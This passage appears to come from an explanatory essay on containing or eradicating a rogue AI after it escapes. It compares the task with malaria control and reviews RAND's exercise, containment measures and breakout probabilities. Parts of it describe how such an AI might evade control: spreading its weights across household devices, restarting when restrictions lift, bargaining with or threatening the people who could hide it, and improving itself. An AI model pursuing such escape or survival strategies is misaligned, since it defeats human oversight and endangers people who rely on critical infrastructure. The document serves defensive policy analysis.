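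Defenders would also have to keep cleaned devices from being reinfected. Deleting a copy from an insecure TV box is like curing malaria in someone who still sleeps among infectious mosquitoes. Fixing the flaw that let the copy in is more like vaccination, but it protects the device only until the AI finds another way in.

A capable AI would differ most from a virus in how quickly it could adapt. Smallpox never became resistant to its vaccine, and mosquitoes took many generations to become resistant to DDT. An AI might try a different approach as soon as the first one failed. In Anthropic's tests, small models that left notes for later copies raised their success rate at setting up an AI from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The notes helped with installation rather than with resisting removal, but the tests show that copies can pass on what they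 learn without any change to their weights.

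## Could a rogue AI be contained indefinitely, and would that be the better choice?

Containing a rogue AI means preventing it from growing or doing serious harm, while accepting that some copies may survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats containment as the first stage of responding to a hostile AI. Defenders take away its ability to operate freely, then eliminate it, and only then lift the restrictions. But if defenders could not find every copy, the elimination stage might never end, and some restrictions would have to stay for decades.

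### What defenders would have to keep doing

The most direct measure is to deny the AI computing power. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI operating worldwide would depend on: data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots. He sorts containment measures into three classes by how much of this infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Measures against a hostile AI | Likely damage from the measures |
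|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AIs against it; at most, shutting down one data centre | Small by comparison |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, cutting or dividing networks, disabling robots | Severe, with shortages of goods if networks stay down for days |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

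Only the milder measures could last for decades. Gruetzemacher suggests that leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected might contain a rogue AI indefinitely, even after the power came back. But he doubts that anyone would choose this unless the AI had already done nearly existential damage.

Under a less drastic programme that people could tolerate, cloud companies would check who was renting large amounts of computing power, and companies that sell access to AI models would close accounts that a rogue agent was using. Governments would keep track of computing resources, as *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

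Defenders would also have to protect the systems that a surviving copy could use to do harm. Gruetzemacher's examples include robots that stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their authorisation, and power stations that staff can always shut down by hand. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each AI system only the access its task requires.

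Stix and colleagues focus mainly on preventing a first escape, but they too expect the work to be permanent. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Giving these systems good goals would not remove the danger, because they could still malfunction. Society would have to hold this vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

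Finally, defenders would have to keep finding and removing copies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are useful when somebody can observe the model's behaviour, but much less so for a copy on a device that nobody examines. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks lacked clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

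### RAND's exercise with rogue agents

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise that explored how American officials might handle such a crisis. RAND ran it four times, each with 11 to 14 players acting as senior members of the US National Security Council, some of whom had held such posts. The players first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun taking control of factories.

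If the players blamed China for the attack, they wanted to act quickly to deter it elsewhere, particularly around Taiwan. But if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so a government that wrongly blamed China might start a confrontation with the country whose help it most needed.

They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and chose to protect critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These are all forms of containment, which a government can begin before it fully understands its opponent.

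Carrying them out would have been difficult because the players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down only those. They would have needed information from the companies that owned the networks. By the second stage, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise is good evidence about what officials would find missing in a crisis, but not about whether containment would work, because RAND's staff wrote the scenario and decided how far the AI had spread.

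### Could defences hold against a superintelligence?

The most ambitious form of containment would protect society even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that this may be feasible, because such an AI would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, and eventually use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. Intelligence alone cannot break a one-time pad, because the encrypted text could equally well stand for any message of that length.

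AIvan could still try to persuade somebody to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to approve anything important. Suppose an AI has a one-in-five chance of persuading any one official and needs three to agree. If the three decide independently, its chance of success is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Over a hundred attempts at different sites, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but it would probably be exposed long before then, because every official who refused could raise the alarm. Its chance of success on each attempt would be much higher if the same threat or forged order would convince all three.

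Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their argument a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Some of the defences they discuss have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. A country also has an enormous number of systems to protect, and improving them could take years. *Option control* discusses a more pessimistic hypothesis, that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is right, hardening these systems could at best delay defeat while people built an AI they could trust.

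These objections have less force against weaker AIs, which defenders are likely to face first. Hardening also protects against human hackers and ordinary breakdowns, so governments can justify it even if no AI ever goes rogue. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. The history of malaria control offers some support for such durable measures. Window screens and better houses kept protecting people after spraying stopped, and a manual shutdown switch would likewise remain useful after the public lost interest in rogue AI.

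### How containment could fail in the way malaria control did

Successful containment could weaken support for continuing it. Ceylon stopped most of its malaria spraying in 1963, when it had only 17 cases. A contained AI could be even easier to mistake for one that was gone. Gruetzemacher expects that it would probably stay hidden, and that people would be strongly tempted to restore the systems they had disconnected. After ten years without an incident, a finance minister could reasonably ask whether the programme was still containing the AI or the AI no longer existed.

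Political support may be weak from the start. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports an early 2025 survey of 24 American experts. They considered 11 types of legal and policy measures, doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The results suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The survey came before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

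Defenders' tools would lose their effectiveness, as insecticides did, because the AI could alter its weights and look for new security flaws. The tools might stop working in days rather than years, so the programme would need researchers for as long as the AI survived.

The work would also depend on a few organisations. The malaria campaign suffered badly when the United States, its main donor, stopped paying. With AI, expertise might be the scarce resource. Players in RAND's exercise noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, which could go bankrupt or move their staff to other work.

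Still, rich countries would have more reason to keep paying for containment of a rogue AI than they had to keep funding malaria control. They could stop funding malaria control abroad without much danger to their own people, whereas a rogue AI would threaten their own computers. They would have less reason to pay to replace insecure devices in poorer countries, although a copy of the AI that survived there could reach their computers within seconds.

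### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike mosquitoes, a rogue AI could prepare for containment before it began. It could also wait for the restrictions to end, whereas a dormant malaria parasite can't time its return to the end of a spraying campaign. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that divides its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a simple program to follow the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are lifting their restrictions, the program links the pieces and restarts the AI with instructions the AI wrote beforehand. The AI would run slowly, but it would know why its first attempt had failed.

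An AI could also bargain. It might offer money or useful work to people who hid it, or threaten those who did not. Players in RAND's exercise wanted to understand the AI's motives and find a way to communicate with it. Bargaining could also help the defenders if an AI agreed to limit its activities in return for being allowed to survive, but they would need a way to check that it kept the agreement. A public commitment to eradication would make such a deal harder. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI may take large risks if it expects people to replace it soon, and an AI that expected to be deleted would have just as little to lose.

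A rogue AI might also become more capable while defenders were containing it. It could improve its own software or switch to a better open-weight model. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* suggests that the AI might hold back from designing a more capable successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals. That uncertainty would restrain only an AI that cared about its goals and had not found a way to pass them on.

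The consequences of a lapse could also be much worse than with malaria. Uganda reduced malaria again by resuming spraying. Gruetzemacher uses a definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which regaining control of an AI is "extremely costly or impossible". If it is impossible, a second campaign could not undo the lapse.

Other differences favour the defenders. Nobody can count all the mosquitoes in a country, but chip makers' sales and shipping records can show where most advanced AI chips went, and defenders can cut the power to a data centre. They can also use AI to search for copies and repair security flaws. As with eradication, their advantage is greatest against the largest models.

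Stored weights may also become less dangerous with age, unlike frozen smallpox virus, which becomes more dangerous as fewer people remain immune. A model stored in 2026 and restarted in 2046 could face defences designed by much more capable AIs. Those defences would help only if people installed them and the old model could not upgrade itself.

### Would containment last 50 years?

The balance between these advantages determines whether a breakout, meaning an escape from containment that causes a catastrophe, becomes more or less likely over time. If the chance of a breakout is 1 per cent a year, containment has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, as in the example of lapses in malaria control. At 0.1 per cent a year, it has about a 95 per cent chance. These yearly figures are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable way to estimate them.

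| Chance of a breakout in the first year | Change each year | Containment lasts 10 years | Containment lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | None | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | Falls by a tenth | 94% | 91% |
| 0.1% | Rises by a tenth | 98% | 30% |

How the risk of containment failing changes over time can matter more than how high it is at the start. In the last row, the first-year risk is a tenth of that in the row above, but it grows to more than 10 per cent a year by the end. Containment looks safer than in the row above over the first ten years, but is only a third as likely to last 50. Ten years without a failure would therefore be poor evidence that containment could continue indefinitely.

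If the risk of a breakout stays the same every year, a breakout eventually becomes almost certain, so containment cannot last indefinitely. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by a tenth each year, containment has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. For the risk to keep falling, the defences have to improve faster than the AI does.

Now suppose that defenders can instead attempt eradication, with a 50 per cent chance of success. If they fail, the surviving copies are harder to contain and the yearly chance of a breakout doubles. Starting from a constant 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding a breakout for 50 years is:

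0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98⁵⁰ = 68 per cent

That is better than the 61 per cent from containment alone. But the attempt might cause a disaster as bad as a breakout, for example by shutting down power across several continents. If the chance of such a disaster is above about 11 per cent, containment is safer.

If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent, the attempt raises the chance of avoiding a breakout only from 95.1 to 95.2 per cent. A one-in-800 chance of causing such a disaster would cancel that benefit. The better containment works, the less risk is worth taking to attempt eradication. This comparison leaves out money and the lesser harm that contained copies might do. Both would favour eradication if containment were expensive or leaky.

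### When should defenders attempt eradication?

Immediate eradication makes most sense just after an AI escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable AI is operating independently but still relies on a few machines that defenders can identify. Shutting down an entire data centre might then be justified. Waiting even a month could leave far more copies to find. Speed also matters if the AI is rapidly becoming more capable, because a difficult attempt now may have a better chance than any later one.

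Trying to eradicate a rogue AI becomes more dangerous once copies are widespread. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders should adopt more drastic measures only when the damage from the AI is roughly as great as the damage the measures would cause. Cutting off power could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water. In RAND's exercise, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians acting on their own would wreck systems needed for the response.

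A failed attempt at eradication would also tend to leave behind the copies that hid best. The AI could learn how its opponents search and which machines they overlook. Governments that had accepted a long shutdown without success might refuse to cooperate again.

Long-term containment makes the most sense when a rogue AI's copies are numerous but weak. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents on cloud servers and household devices, whose numbers would make them hard to eradicate. People already manage computer viruses in a similar way, by updating software and repairing infected machines. Even if defenders removed every copy of a public model that the agents used, somebody could publish another suitable one the following week. Better security would protect people from agents running on either model.

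Containment can also buy time for a better attempt at eradication. In the example with a 1 per cent yearly risk, containment has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Waiting ten years would improve the overall odds if research raised the chance of successful eradication from 50 per cent to more than about 56 per cent. This gain seems modest, but the AI could use the same ten years to hide more copies or improve itself. If that lowered the chance of success, waiting would worsen the overall odds.

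Researchers disagree about whether to remove a rogue AI's copies or contain them first. Vermeer suggests that defenders might first send AI tools to remove the copies, then shut down networks to limit further spread. Gruetzemacher would shut down infrastructure first, because that restrains the AI sooner, and use hunter AIs afterwards. His order seems better for an emergency, but hunter AIs cannot reach copies across a network that defenders have disconnected. Defenders might have to reopen networks one section at a time and search each before connecting it to the next.

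Governments would also need to decide in advance what would justify moving from containment to eradication. A reasonable test might require a search method that had found nearly all the copies hidden in trials, and a way to remove the rogue AI without shutting down essential services. After 1969, malaria programmes kept eradication as their ultimate goal, but many lacked the money even for steady control. Governments that contained an AI while hoping to eradicate it later would have to pay for both daily defence and research, possibly for decades in which nothing seemed to happen.
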